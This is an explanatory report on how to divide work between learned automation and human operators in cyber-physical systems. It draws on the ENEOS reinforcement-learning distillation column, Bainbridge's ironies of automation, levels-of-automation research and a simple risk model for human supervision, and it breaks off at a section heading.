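# Human-centred AI automation in cyber-physical systems: how much to automate and what to leave to the operator

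## Operators, control loops and what AI changes

In a cyber-physical system, software reads sensors and drives physical equipment, so its errors have physical effects. Examples are aircraft, chemical plants, industrial robots, ships and driverless cars. Most have an operator, such as a pilot, driver, plant operator or remote assistant, who controls or supervises the system while it runs. Human-centred automation aims to divide the work between software and operator so that the operator can actually do the part that remains. The problem is older than AI, and psychologists and engineers first worked on it for process plants and autopilots. Designers used to leave some jobs to people because they had no rules that worked. Learned software can now take over such jobs, which has reopened the problem.

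### One loop in a chemical plant

In Yokkaichi, Japan, the synthetic rubber maker ENEOS Materials runs a distillation column that separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story by Yokogawa, the automation company that worked with ENEOS on the column, describes the control problem. The liquid level in the column must stay constant because fluctuations harm the product. The column also needs heat, and ENEOS would rather use waste heat than pay for steam.

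A loop of four steps controls the column. Instruments measure the level (sense). A controller compares the measurement with the target and works out new valve settings (decide). The valves move (act). This changes the flow of heat and liquid, and after a delay the level changes (physical response). The instruments measure the new level on the next pass.

An operator can enter this loop at any step, by checking a suspicious sensor against another gauge, choosing the valve settings or approving those a computer proposes, or moving a valve or stopping equipment by hand. The operator can also stay outside the loop and set only its target and limits. At Yokkaichi, operators used to decide the settings of two valves and adjust them about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an account of an ENEOS talk at Yokogawa's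 2026 user conference. The plant's distributed control system (DCS), the computer network that runs its ordinary loops, could not manage these valves well. Its more advanced conventional controls could not either, partly because the weather kept disturbing the column.

### What a learned controller changes

The commonest conventional controller is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Write *e(t)* for the gap between the target and the measured level at time *t*. The controller's output *u(t)*, here a valve setting, is

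u(t) = K_p · e(t) + K_i · ∫ e(t) dt + K_d · de(t)/dt

The first term responds to the present gap, the second to the accumulated gap, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. An engineer chooses the three constants and can check them later. With a reasonable model of the column, the engineer can also calculate which values will make the level oscillate. Many of the possible faults can be listed, such as a stuck valve, a drifting sensor or a badly chosen constant.

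A learned controller replaces this function with u = π(s; θ), where *s* is all the measurements the controller receives and *θ* is the parameters set by training. In reinforcement learning, the method used at Yokkaichi, the software tries actions, receives a numerical score for their results, and adjusts *θ* to raise the total score. Engineers write the score and the training procedure, but no one writes the rule that links a given set of readings to a given valve movement.

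In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) distinguish conventional automation, which follows fixed rules for predefined tasks, from learned systems, which derive their decisions from data and are often opaque. An operator who disagrees with a PID controller can work out why it moved a valve, but with a learned controller the operator can often see only that the valve moved.

Engineers also lose a written rule that they could check line by line for how each part might fail, and there are too many combinations of readings to try them all. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in power, transport and other critical infrastructure, distinguishes uncertainty that statistics can represent from surprises that exceed a system's modelling assumptions. According to the paper, an AI system facing a genuinely new situation may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines,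 repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. An operator would need a different remedy for each and cannot know beforehand which to expect.

Conventional controllers also have limits, but whoever wrote their rules has a fair idea of where those limits are. Liu and Xu describe how a pre-programmed machine enters a blind zone when its surroundings change beyond the scope of its rules, and then depends on human judgement. The limits of a learned controller depend on what its training happened to include and, outside those conditions, on behaviour that nobody chose.

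### Plants under AI control

ENEOS and Yokogawa began their joint project in August 2020. They used Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an algorithm developed by Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it, so that early mistakes would not affect the plant. Engineers then checked the controller's behaviour against their knowledge of the process, and sent the model back for more training if its actions were hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, Control Global reports, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the settings they accepted into the DCS themselves.

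The team closed the loop only after that. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI ran the column for 35 days with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. A revised model started in April 2022 and ran through the following year, in which seasonal temperatures varied by about 40°C and the feedstock changed daily. Steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control. ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023, as Yokogawa (2023) announced, and by 2026 it had been in routine production for more than four years.

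The operators now supervise the AI and can stop it and go back to conventional operation. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the case. Written rules limit what the AI may do, and the plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks, devices that automatically block or shut down equipment when conditions become unsafe.

The operators in Yokogawa's customer story had the authority to intervene but lacked a good way to tell when they should. During the 35-day run, they telephoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. The run was going well, so stopping the AI would have gained nothing. But its valve movements might have looked just as odd if it had been failing and needed to be stopped.

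Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia is a larger case, where several coordinated FKDPP agents control the unit that uses amine, a chemical solvent, to remove acid gases from natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that the companies introduced the agents in three phases, again starting with training on a simulator, and connected them to Yokogawa's CENTUM VP control system so that the plant's existing safety functions still apply. In the initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10–15% and power use by about 5%. The companies also reported a "significant decrease" in manual intervention but did not quantify it. They were still evaluating the system in detail in October 2025.

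A year later, Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a release of 17 November, announced a version of CENTUM with AI functions as standard, on sale two days later. Plants will therefore be able to buy learned control without first running a project like the one at Yokkaichi, which took 17 months from the start of work to the first autonomous run.

All these figures come from the vendor and its customers, and the 40% saving is relative to people operating two valves by hand. Four years of production still show that a learned controller can cope with ordinary variation for a long time, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would handle surprises. Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI as able to handle, "to a certain extent", situations it has not met before, but seasonal and feedstock changes are the kind of variation that a simulator built from plant data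 can include.

### Bainbridge's ironies

"Ironies of Automation", a paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), examines what happens to an operator whose work shrinks in this way. Bainbridge criticised designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and therefore try to eliminate them.

Her first objection is that designers are human too, and their errors can be a major source of operating problems. She admits that evidence for this was hard to find, because people who had collected such data were reluctant to publish figures that were difficult to interpret. The rest of her argument builds on her second objection, that a designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves behind every task the designer cannot think how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the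 operator in doing them.

The operator's two most important remaining tasks are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation undermines the operator's ability to do either. Taking over requires skill at the controls, but physical skills deteriorate without use, as Bainbridge writes in a passage that Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic don't you think* (2018) reproduces for pilots. Monitoring also takes skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the point that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or for. The machine now does the routine work that used to keep operators practised and attentive. Taking away the easy parts of a task can therefore make the difficult parts harder, as Bainbridge says in a line that Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes. The more advanced the control system, the more may depend on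 the operator's rare contributions, and the more training the operator needs.

Yokkaichi fits the argument closely. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, the AI would have relieved the operators of roughly 140,000 adjustments in four years of continuous running. If an operator stops the AI today, the column goes back to conventional operation, which for these two valves meant adjustment by hand. The backup is therefore a skill that the operators no longer need to practise while the AI is running. However, staff at the plant said they had gained know-how by watching the AI make valve movements no human would have thought of, so supervision can build skill as well as weaken it. Also, neither company has reported a botched return to manual control.

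The argument applies fully only where safety depends on a person taking over, as it does in an aircraft in flight. Many plants have a fallback state, a low-risk condition such as automatic shutdown that the system can reach without human help. In those plants, the company may lose production if an operator is out of practice, but without anyone being endangered.

Later research introduced two terms that help describe what Bainbridge's operator loses. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. On a distillation column, an operator might see that the level has risen, understand that a drop in steam supply caused it, and expect it to reach the alarm limit within ten minutes. An operator can also see the new level on a display without knowing why it changed or what it will do next. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness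 and skill in people who watch automation instead of doing the task. Awareness can slip within a shift, while skill fades over months, and a person who has lost either may be unable to run the system by hand when the automation fails. Learned control adds to the difficulty because it is harder for operators to work out why it acted and predict what it will do next.

### Billings and human-centred automation

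Aviation met these problems early, and Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed the idea of human-centred automation in that field. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, looked for ways to make automation as effective a tool as possible for pilots while improving safety and preserving human authority. He sorted cockpit devices into three groups: control automation, such as an autopilot; information automation, which gathers and displays data; and management automation, which helps plan and direct the flight. The grouping is useful because automation can influence what pilots know and intend even when they fly the aircraft themselves. Billings (1996), in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, extended the work to air traffic management, drawing on incidents and a few serious accidents in highly automated aircraft.

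Billings based his case for authority on responsibility. Sidney Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, recalls Billings objecting to a plan for air traffic control because the human controller would ultimately be held responsible, and nobody can be responsible for something over which they lack full authority. A stop button alone does not give operators this authority. The operators at Yokkaichi had one but still had to phone a manager to find out whether to press it.

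The opposite approach is technology-centred automation, in which designers automate a task because the technology is available. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, tells designers to automate only where doing so supports the user. It warns that automation meant to reduce workload can instead increase it, or cause distraction, boredom and complacency.

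Industry 5.0 researchers want cyber-physical systems in manufacturing to adapt to the worker. This would put a second control loop around the person. Sensors would estimate fatigue or mental load, software would change the schedule or the division of tasks and explain the change, and the worker could object. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, reviewed 39 papers and found no publicly documented, validated system that closes this loop. Sensing is the most advanced part, but it is still fragile. In one factory study of 43 workers, fatigue models trained on one demographic group did markedly worse on others. For now, designers mostly have to fit the job to the person in advance.

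### Four modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen offer a vocabulary for the arrangements open to a designer, with four modes that differ in what the person does.

| Mode | The person's part | Example | Condition that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | None in routine operation; the system runs within preset safety limits and fallbacks | Balancing load on a power grid within milliseconds | People are too slow to act, and the design itself assures safety |
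| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt, override or take control | Predictive maintenance of equipment | Operation is stable, but the AI may misread a physical anomaly |
| Human in the loop | Must approve before the system acts | Restoring service after an outage | An error could cause major harm, so approval has to come first |
| Human in command | Sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalation | Managing a large infrastructure failure or a cyberattack | The situation is exceptional and calls for political, legal or ethical judgement |

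They treat these as ideal types that one system can combine or switch between, as Yokkaichi did. The operators there were in the loop for six months, while they typed in the settings, and have been on the loop since. People also decide how far the level may stray from its target, currently 5% either way, which is a modest form of command. Approval was feasible because the valves needed adjusting only every 15 minutes. On a grid that must respond in milliseconds, an approval step would stop the system from working.

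The scheme is based on a reading of standards, law and earlier research, without new experiments, and its conditions can conflict. For example, a decision may be both too fast for a person and too consequential to leave to a machine. Long stable operation is the condition for putting a human on the loop, but Bainbridge expected it to leave supervisors unpractised. Putting a human in command does not ensure good decisions in a crisis either. Sharma and Pursiainen note that stress, information overload and bias degrade human decisions in the same situations that the AI is most likely to be unable to handle. Choosing a mode assigns the person a role but does not establish that he or she can perform it.

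### The order of the decisions

The designer first chooses which tasks to automate and how far, at each stage from gathering information to carrying out an action. That choice leaves a provisional job for the operator. The designer then calculates whether a person in that job lowers the risk at all, given that people miss failures and sometimes interrupt a system that is working correctly. If the operator does lower the risk, the designer has to keep that person alert, informed and practised.

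The report then covers how control passes back to the operator, how long that takes, and how the operator and the machine can work on the same task at once. Some failures will get past any supervisor, so the designer also needs limits on what the AI can do that work even if nobody notices a problem. Once those limits are in place, it is reasonable to ask how many machines one person can supervise remotely and whether some systems can run without an operator. The final topics are testing the people and machines as a whole system and deciding who is accountable when it fails.

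## Choosing which tasks to automate, and how far

### The Fitts list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues compared people and machines in a report on air traffic control. They thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and using judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine actions, calculating and doing several things at once. Engineers call this comparison the Fitts list, or the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer who uses it breaks a job into functions and gives each one to whichever side does it better.

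The list is out of date. A designer following it would have left the two valves at Yokkaichi to the operators, but a learned controller now sets them. Designers therefore have to repeat the comparison as technology changes, and they need data each time. In 1985, Harold Price warned that such methods need large quantities of data on human performance, matched to the conditions of the new design, and that these data did not exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), who study operators in nuclear control-room simulators, quote his warning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and think he has been proved right.

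### Ten levels and four stages

Under the Fitts list, each function goes wholly to the person or wholly to the machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working at MIT on remotely operated undersea vehicles, described the steps in between as part of a ten-level scale. Later writers usually cite the scale in a simplified form.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
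| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

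The human is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at levels 6 and 7. At levels 8 and 9, the human may not know that the system has acted, and so has little chance to intervene.

The scale covers choosing an action and carrying it out, but little of the work that comes before. Software that reads every instrument, filters the alarms and identifies the likely fault still counts as level 1 if it offers no options, although the operator may rely on it for everything they know about the plant's condition. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level, so a designer can automate the analysis fully and leave the choice of action to a person.

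### One fault handled in two ways

Suppose the steam supply to a distillation column like the one at Yokkaichi weakens. Less liquid boils off, so the level at the bottom of the column starts to rise and will reach the alarm limit in ten minutes. Here are two ways to divide the work between the operator and the automation.

| Stage | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software collects the readings and flags the rising level | Same as A |
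| Analysing it | Software concludes that the column is short of heat and forecasts the alarm | Same as A |
| Choosing an action | The operator decides whether to add steam, cut the feed or draw off liquid | Software selects a new steam setting and gives the operator 60 seconds to veto it |
| Carrying it out | The operator enters the setting | Software moves the valve |

In Design A, the operator has to know what each valve does to the column and uses that knowledge every time the level drifts. In Design B, the operator reads a proposal and usually does nothing. As long as the software is right, Design B is better because it responds sooner and leaves the operator free to look after other equipment.

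Now suppose the steam supply is fine and the level has not risen, but the sensor has drifted and reads too high. Both designs begin with the same wrong diagnosis. In Design B, the software adds steam until the reading returns to its target. The display then shows a steady level while the real level falls, and the column may eventually run dry. The operator in Design A could make the same mistake, but would have to open the steam valve repeatedly and might notice that the column was using more steam than its feed could explain. The operator in Design B could notice this too, but has no routine task that involves checking steam use.

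Design B takes two of Design A's tasks away from the operator but also adds work. The operator must learn how the software picks its settings, judge within a minute whether a proposal is wrong, and know what the column will do after a veto. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that automation changes the nature of human work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so a list of who does what misses automation's main effects. They want designers to ask instead how people and automation can get along together. That is a better question, but it does not settle whether to build A or B. That choice depends on how much operators lose when software chooses the actions.

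### A meta-analysis of 18 experiments

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues (2014) tried to measure that loss by combining 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, counting both the stages it covers and how independently it acts at each stage, which is called its level. Within each experiment, they gave manual work rank 0 and ranked a condition higher if it had a higher level at the same stage or added a later stage. Design B would rank above Design A. The method cannot rank a system with very strong automation of analysis against one with weak automation of action, because nobody knows how many levels at one stage equal one level at another. None of the 18 experiments included such a pair.

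They also ranked the results. If two conditions differed significantly, the better one got the higher rank, and otherwise they tied. The agreement between the two rankings is Kendall's tau, which in the version that allows for ties is

τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

Here *N* is the number of pairs of conditions, *C* the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, *D* the number they put in opposite orders, and *T₁* and *T₂* the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people perform best with the highest and equally well with the other two. Then *N* = 3, *C* = 2, *D* = 0 and the results contain one tie, so τ = 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Onnasch and her colleagues averaged τ across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the direction they expected.

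| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average τ | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and, less certainly, with lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when people had to take over. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The effect resembles Bainbridge's argument, with the added claim that the loss grows with the degree of automation.

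The benefit to routine performance is much better established than the harm to performance after a failure. A two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would double the p-values, and only the result for routine performance would stay below 0.05. The correlations also use only ranks. They indicate how consistently people did worse after a failure, but a designer cannot convert −0.337 into seconds of delay or missed faults.

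Six of the experiments compared systems that analyse information with systems that also choose actions, which makes them the most useful for a choice like that between A and B. In those six, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues suggest this is because people who choose actions themselves understand the situation better than people who watch a machine choose. If manual takeover matters, they advise that the operator keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no support for the popular rule that a medium degree of automation is best, since each step up seemed to have some drawback.

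However, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, so −0.90 is the average of two values, −0.816 and −1. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reported one of them, and the same three researchers had reported the other a year earlier. The boundary makes psychological sense, but one team's work with automated decision aids is weak evidence for a general design rule. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives the boundary some indirect support from a simulated flying task. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left them to decide whether to release the weapon than they did under full automation.

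### Does the trade-off hold for professional crews?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the other four separately and found little sign of a trade-off. Airline pilots' routine performance improved with the degree of automation, but nobody measured their performance after a failure. For air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no significant effect on any measure. Of the two studies of military personnel, one found no effect on routine performance and the other found that it got worse. The statistics for the whole set may therefore describe people who had learned a simple task a few hours earlier.

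Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the prediction with data from a 2002 experiment at the Halden project in Norway. Eight licensed crews worked through operating procedures in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator, using a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. While they were testing the plant's pressure relief system, a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close a second valve to isolate it. Later disturbances in the same scenario made the stuck valve matter again.

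The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the valve. Situation awareness increased with more automation, contrary to the prediction. The size of this effect was 0.30, according to the slides of Jamieson and Skraaning's talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, so the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the relevant variation in situation awareness scores.

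Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where DOA stands for degree of automation, that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection, of five, is that a valve failed but the procedure system helping the crew never did. More help from a working system might well make a crew better at handling a broken valve, but the experiment did not test how the crew would cope if the system gave wrong instructions. It also did not measure routine performance, which is one half of the trade-off between routine work and handling failures. And eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.

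Their other two objections concern the awareness questionnaire and the operators' own ratings. The questionnaire asked how important various plant readings had been, but an operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. The operators also reported more trouble staying in the loop at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight.

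Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To answer the point about numbers, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series. The effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70), although the calculated statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size, was 0.94. They have also argued that operators may rate a new system badly because it is unfamiliar or they dislike it. They point out that process control has no well-validated alternative to their awareness measure. This is true, but it does not make their measure more informative about the state of a valve.

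The objection that the procedure system never failed still seems valid to me, but it narrows the disagreement. The experiment is reasonable evidence that automating procedures need not make professionals worse at handling faults in the plant. It is little help in judging the effects of software that misleads them, as the drifting sensor did in Design B. Skraaning and Jamieson later argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly in some cases and too broadly in others, and used three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. A pilot who has to take over because a sensor fed bad data to a working autopilot will not much care which component was at fault, but the difference matters to the designer because an experiment on one kind of failure may not predict how operators will respond to another.

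Other evidence from Halden and its partners is mixed. In an earlier experiment on procedure automation at a French simulator, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, the participants were mostly engineers, worked alone and did not have to use the system. In a 2009 study where automation ran the plant from cold start-up to half power, experts searched the records and identified 17 moments when operators had probably fallen out of the loop. After further analysis, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

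They also had trouble measuring the degree of automation. For a 1998 experiment, experts had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. When the two researchers tried to reproduce this from logs of how many automatic devices were running and for how long, they could get almost any classification, depending on the formula. A real control room has interlocks, controllers and automatic sequences running at once, so there may be no single degree to assign. This matters less to a designer comparing two versions of one function, as in the column example, than to one who wants to label a whole plant.

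### Later tests, and what they leave open for AI

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared systems on either side of the boundary. In a simulation, 204 university students acted as air traffic controllers. For half of them, software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided which pairs would come too close and told one aircraft to climb. For the other half, the software gave that order itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

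Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts but resolved about as many of them. The reduction in their workload was not statistically significant. The experiment did not measure situation awareness or routine conflict detection, so one of the complaints that Wickens and his colleagues made about the nuclear study could also be made about this one.

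People also learn to check software that fails on one conflict in five. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes a "first automation failure effect", in which people used to flawless automation respond badly the first time it fails. A related air traffic experiment with 192 participants used only one failure, and its results complicate the case for stopping at the boundary. The share of people who missed the conflict was 42 percentage points higher when highlighting failed for those who had only highlighting than when automatic resolution failed for those who had no highlighting. The people with only highlighting had apparently come to look only at the aircraft the software marked. But when people had both aids and only the automatic resolution failed, the highlighting helped them catch the failure 23.6 seconds sooner.

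An aid that only supplies information can therefore be as dangerous as one that acts, if it determines where people look. Both of my designs for the column have this weakness because they rely on the software to flag the problem. If the software never flags a fault, leaving the operator to choose the action will not help much.

None of these experiments used a learned system. The software followed fixed rules and failed at moments the experimenters had picked, so participants could learn how often it failed but not under what conditions. An experienced operator might learn which conditions tend to make a learned controller fail, but some failures would still be a complete surprise. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, considers it an open question whether the lumberjack effect persists, intensifies or changes with generative AI.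 According to Pak, researchers established the effect only in trained operators working in bounded domains. However, many of the trained operators in that older research were students.

For now, designers have to choose on incomplete evidence, and I would start with how soon a person might have to take over. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) suggests treating the need for timely takeover as a separate criterion, because it makes awareness and skill much more important. If the column can shut itself down safely, the main risk of Design B is lost production, and its better routine control may well be worth that risk. If the operator must step in within minutes to prevent an accident, the evidence favours Design A, along with some way for the operator to notice problems the software has not flagged.

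### Can high automation go with high human control?

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the person's influence falls as the computer's rises. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2020 that a good design can have high levels of both human control and computer automation, which his framework places on separate axes. A bicycle gives its rider a lot of control with little automation. An airbag is highly automated and gives the driver no control, because the driver would have no time to use it. A digital camera is high on both, since it sets focus and exposure by itself while the photographer picks the subject and the moment and can override the settings. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, cites Shneiderman for the concern that treating AI as a teammate could lead people to lose oversight and control.

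The patient-controlled pain pump, one of Shneiderman's examples, supports his claim that automation and human control can increase together. When the patient presses a button, the pump delivers a fixed dose of a drug such as morphine. It then delivers no more until a set lockout period has passed. With a dose of 1 mg and a lockout of ten minutes, the patient can receive at most 6 mg an hour. Compared with injections that a nurse gives on a schedule, the pump automates more of the work and gives the patient more control over when to get relief.

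But if the patient is still in severe pain after four minutes and presses again, nothing happens. The pump has all the control over this decision, and the patient could have more only if the limit were weaker. A doctor can change the settings, but that gives control to someone else, who may not be in the room. The pump can be high on both axes because its work consists of several decisions made by different parties. When the person and the machine conflict over a single decision, only one can prevail. Shneiderman's framework is a useful reminder that automating one part of a job need not take away control of another, but designers still have to decide which one prevails in a conflict.

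An operator may also have control without being able to use it. In the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, both groups of students could tell an aircraft to climb whenever they saw a conflict, but when the software missed one, the group with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer to intervene. A designer who claims that a system is high on both axes should be able to show that a person can recognise the need to intervene and do so in time.

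### Automation that changes its degree

The degree of automation can vary with conditions. With adaptive automation, the software takes over more of the work when the operator is overloaded and gives some back when the operator has too little to do. The column could run under Design A in quiet hours and switch to Design B when several alarms arrive together. Under a simple rule, the software would estimate workload on a scale from 1 to 10, switch to B above 8 and return to A below 5. The gap between the thresholds keeps the system from switching back and forth when the estimate fluctuates around either threshold.

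In *Teaming With Technology*, a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, Johnson (2025) found that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. However, adaptive automation depends on an accurate estimate of the operator's workload. Griffiths and colleagues point out that by the time performance drops, the operator is already struggling. Physiological measurements could give an earlier warning, but they do not always reliably reflect a person's mental state.

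Griffiths and colleagues paused the simulation every three minutes and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. For each point that a student's workload rose above their own average, the student was 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the software had missed. The figure for fatigue was 1.40. More trust made students 1.36 times more likely to resolve one, perhaps because it reflected a better understanding of the software. An earlier experiment by the same group found no effect of workload, and found that rising trust slowed people down. A rule tuned on one of these experiments could therefore do harm in the other. Few control rooms could stop every three minutes to collect such ratings.

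The workload result suggests a problem with switching to Design B when the operator is busy. A busy operator needs more help but is also less likely to notice the software's mistakes, so the switch would hand over the choice of actions when supervision is weakest. Switching may still be right if the extra help frees enough attention to restore supervision. The experiment cannot show whether it would, because no student changed from one degree of automation to the other. Griffiths and colleagues mention rescheduling tasks as an alternative. Postponing routine paperwork, for instance, would reduce the operator's workload without giving the software more authority.

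The operator can also decide when to switch. Several airlines at first gave their pilots a fixed ladder of automation levels, according to a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. The airlines found that the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features did not form a ladder, because pilots can select them independently and in different combinations, so they changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suits the situation. A pilot who makes the change knows that it has happened, but may not know when software makes it. However, choosing the right combination is an extra task, and the pilot may have to do it at the busiest point of the flight.

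## Calculating whether a human supervisor lowers the risk

Most ways of dividing the work let the operator interrupt the machine. In Design B for the distillation column, for example, the operator can veto each new steam setting. A veto can stop a wrong setting, but it can also stop a right one and leave the column short of heat. A harmful intervention is an operator action that makes a correctly working system less safe. If all dangerous errors are equally serious, a supervisor lowers the risk only by correcting more of them than he or she causes.

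### The basic condition

Let λ be the number of dangerous errors the machine makes in a year, meaning errors that would lead to a dangerous event if nobody stepped in. Let *d* be the fraction of them that the operator corrects in time, and *w* the number of harmful interventions a year. Without a supervisor there are λ dangerous events a year. With one there are

λ(1 − d) + w

which is smaller than λ when

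λd > w

The figures below are invented to show how the condition works.

| | λ | d | w | Events without a supervisor | Events with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI | 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Improved AI, with rarer faults that are harder to catch | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Improved AI, if detection had not fallen | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

The supervisor prevents seven events a year with the early AI but adds half an event a year with the improved one. A company could easily overlook that the supervisor now adds events, because its yearly total would have fallen from 3 to 1.5. To notice, it would have to know how many events would have occurred with the AI alone.

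The supervisor does net harm here because *w* stayed the same while λ fell. People also tend to catch fewer faults when faults are rare, but the last row shows that this is not the main cause. In practice, *w* may well stay the same as the AI improves, because harmful interventions interrupt correct decisions, and a better AI makes at least as many of those. A controller that adjusts valves 96 times a day makes about 35,000 adjustments a year. If the operator wrongly overrides one in 10,000, and one wrong override in ten creates a danger, *w* is 0.35 a year however good the AI is. Operators who learn to trust the AI will override it less often, but they may then let more of its errors through, in which case *d* falls along with *w*.

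The value of *w* also depends on what happens when the operator stops the machine. If a plant can shut itself down safely, the main harm from a needless stop is lost production, and even a mediocre supervisor may satisfy the condition. If the operators at Yokkaichi had stopped the AI during its 35-day run, they would probably have wasted steam. But a driver who grabs the wheel from a car that is correctly avoiding an obstacle may cause a crash.

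For a good machine, λ is hard to measure. Suppose a controller has run for four years without a dangerous error. If errors occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% upper limit on λ is about 0.75 a year (3 divided by the four years). With *d* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.1, a supervisor helps if λ is above 0.11. The four-year record therefore can't show whether the supervisor would prevent several times as many accidents as he or she causes, or would cause accidents without preventing any.

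Errors may also come in clusters. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found that recent errors by AI coding agents helped to predict later ones. Their figures do not apply to physical plants. Neither does one of their explanations, that an agent reuses its own wrong output, because a valve controller takes new readings on each pass. But a drifting sensor can give the controller wrong readings until someone replaces the sensor, so a plant's errors can also cluster.

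Supervision may then be worthwhile only part of the time. With the improved AI (λ = 1, *d* = 0.5 and *w* = 1), half the year's errors might fall in two weeks that the operator can recognise, such as those after a maintenance shutdown. Supervising only in those weeks would correct 0.25 errors and add about 0.04 harmful interventions, leaving 0.79 events a year, compared with 1 with no supervision and 1.5 with constant supervision. The model of Yan and colleagues also includes a penalty for each handoff, which applies to a column that needs time to settle after a change of controller. They assume that the supervisor sees errors promptly, which may not be true with a drifting sensor.

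### Approval or veto

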